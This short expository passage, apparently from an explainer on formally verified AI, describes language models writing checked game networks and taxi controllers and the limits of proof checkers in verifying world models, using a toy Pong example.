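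In 2026, language models wrote board-game networks and taxi controllers. Exact checks confirmed that some of these networks and controllers were perfect and helped a language model correct another, but the rules of each task were exact and known in advance. Some taxi controllers that were perfect on two jobs failed when Gross added a third.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could also help with the world model, by writing it as a readable program for experts to inspect. Their inspection could catch mistakes like the wrong "or" in the toy Pong formula or the missing paddle speed. But a proof checker cannot check whether the model describes the world correctly, so a proof about a robot playing Pong with a real ball would still need accurate measurements of how the ball bounces.
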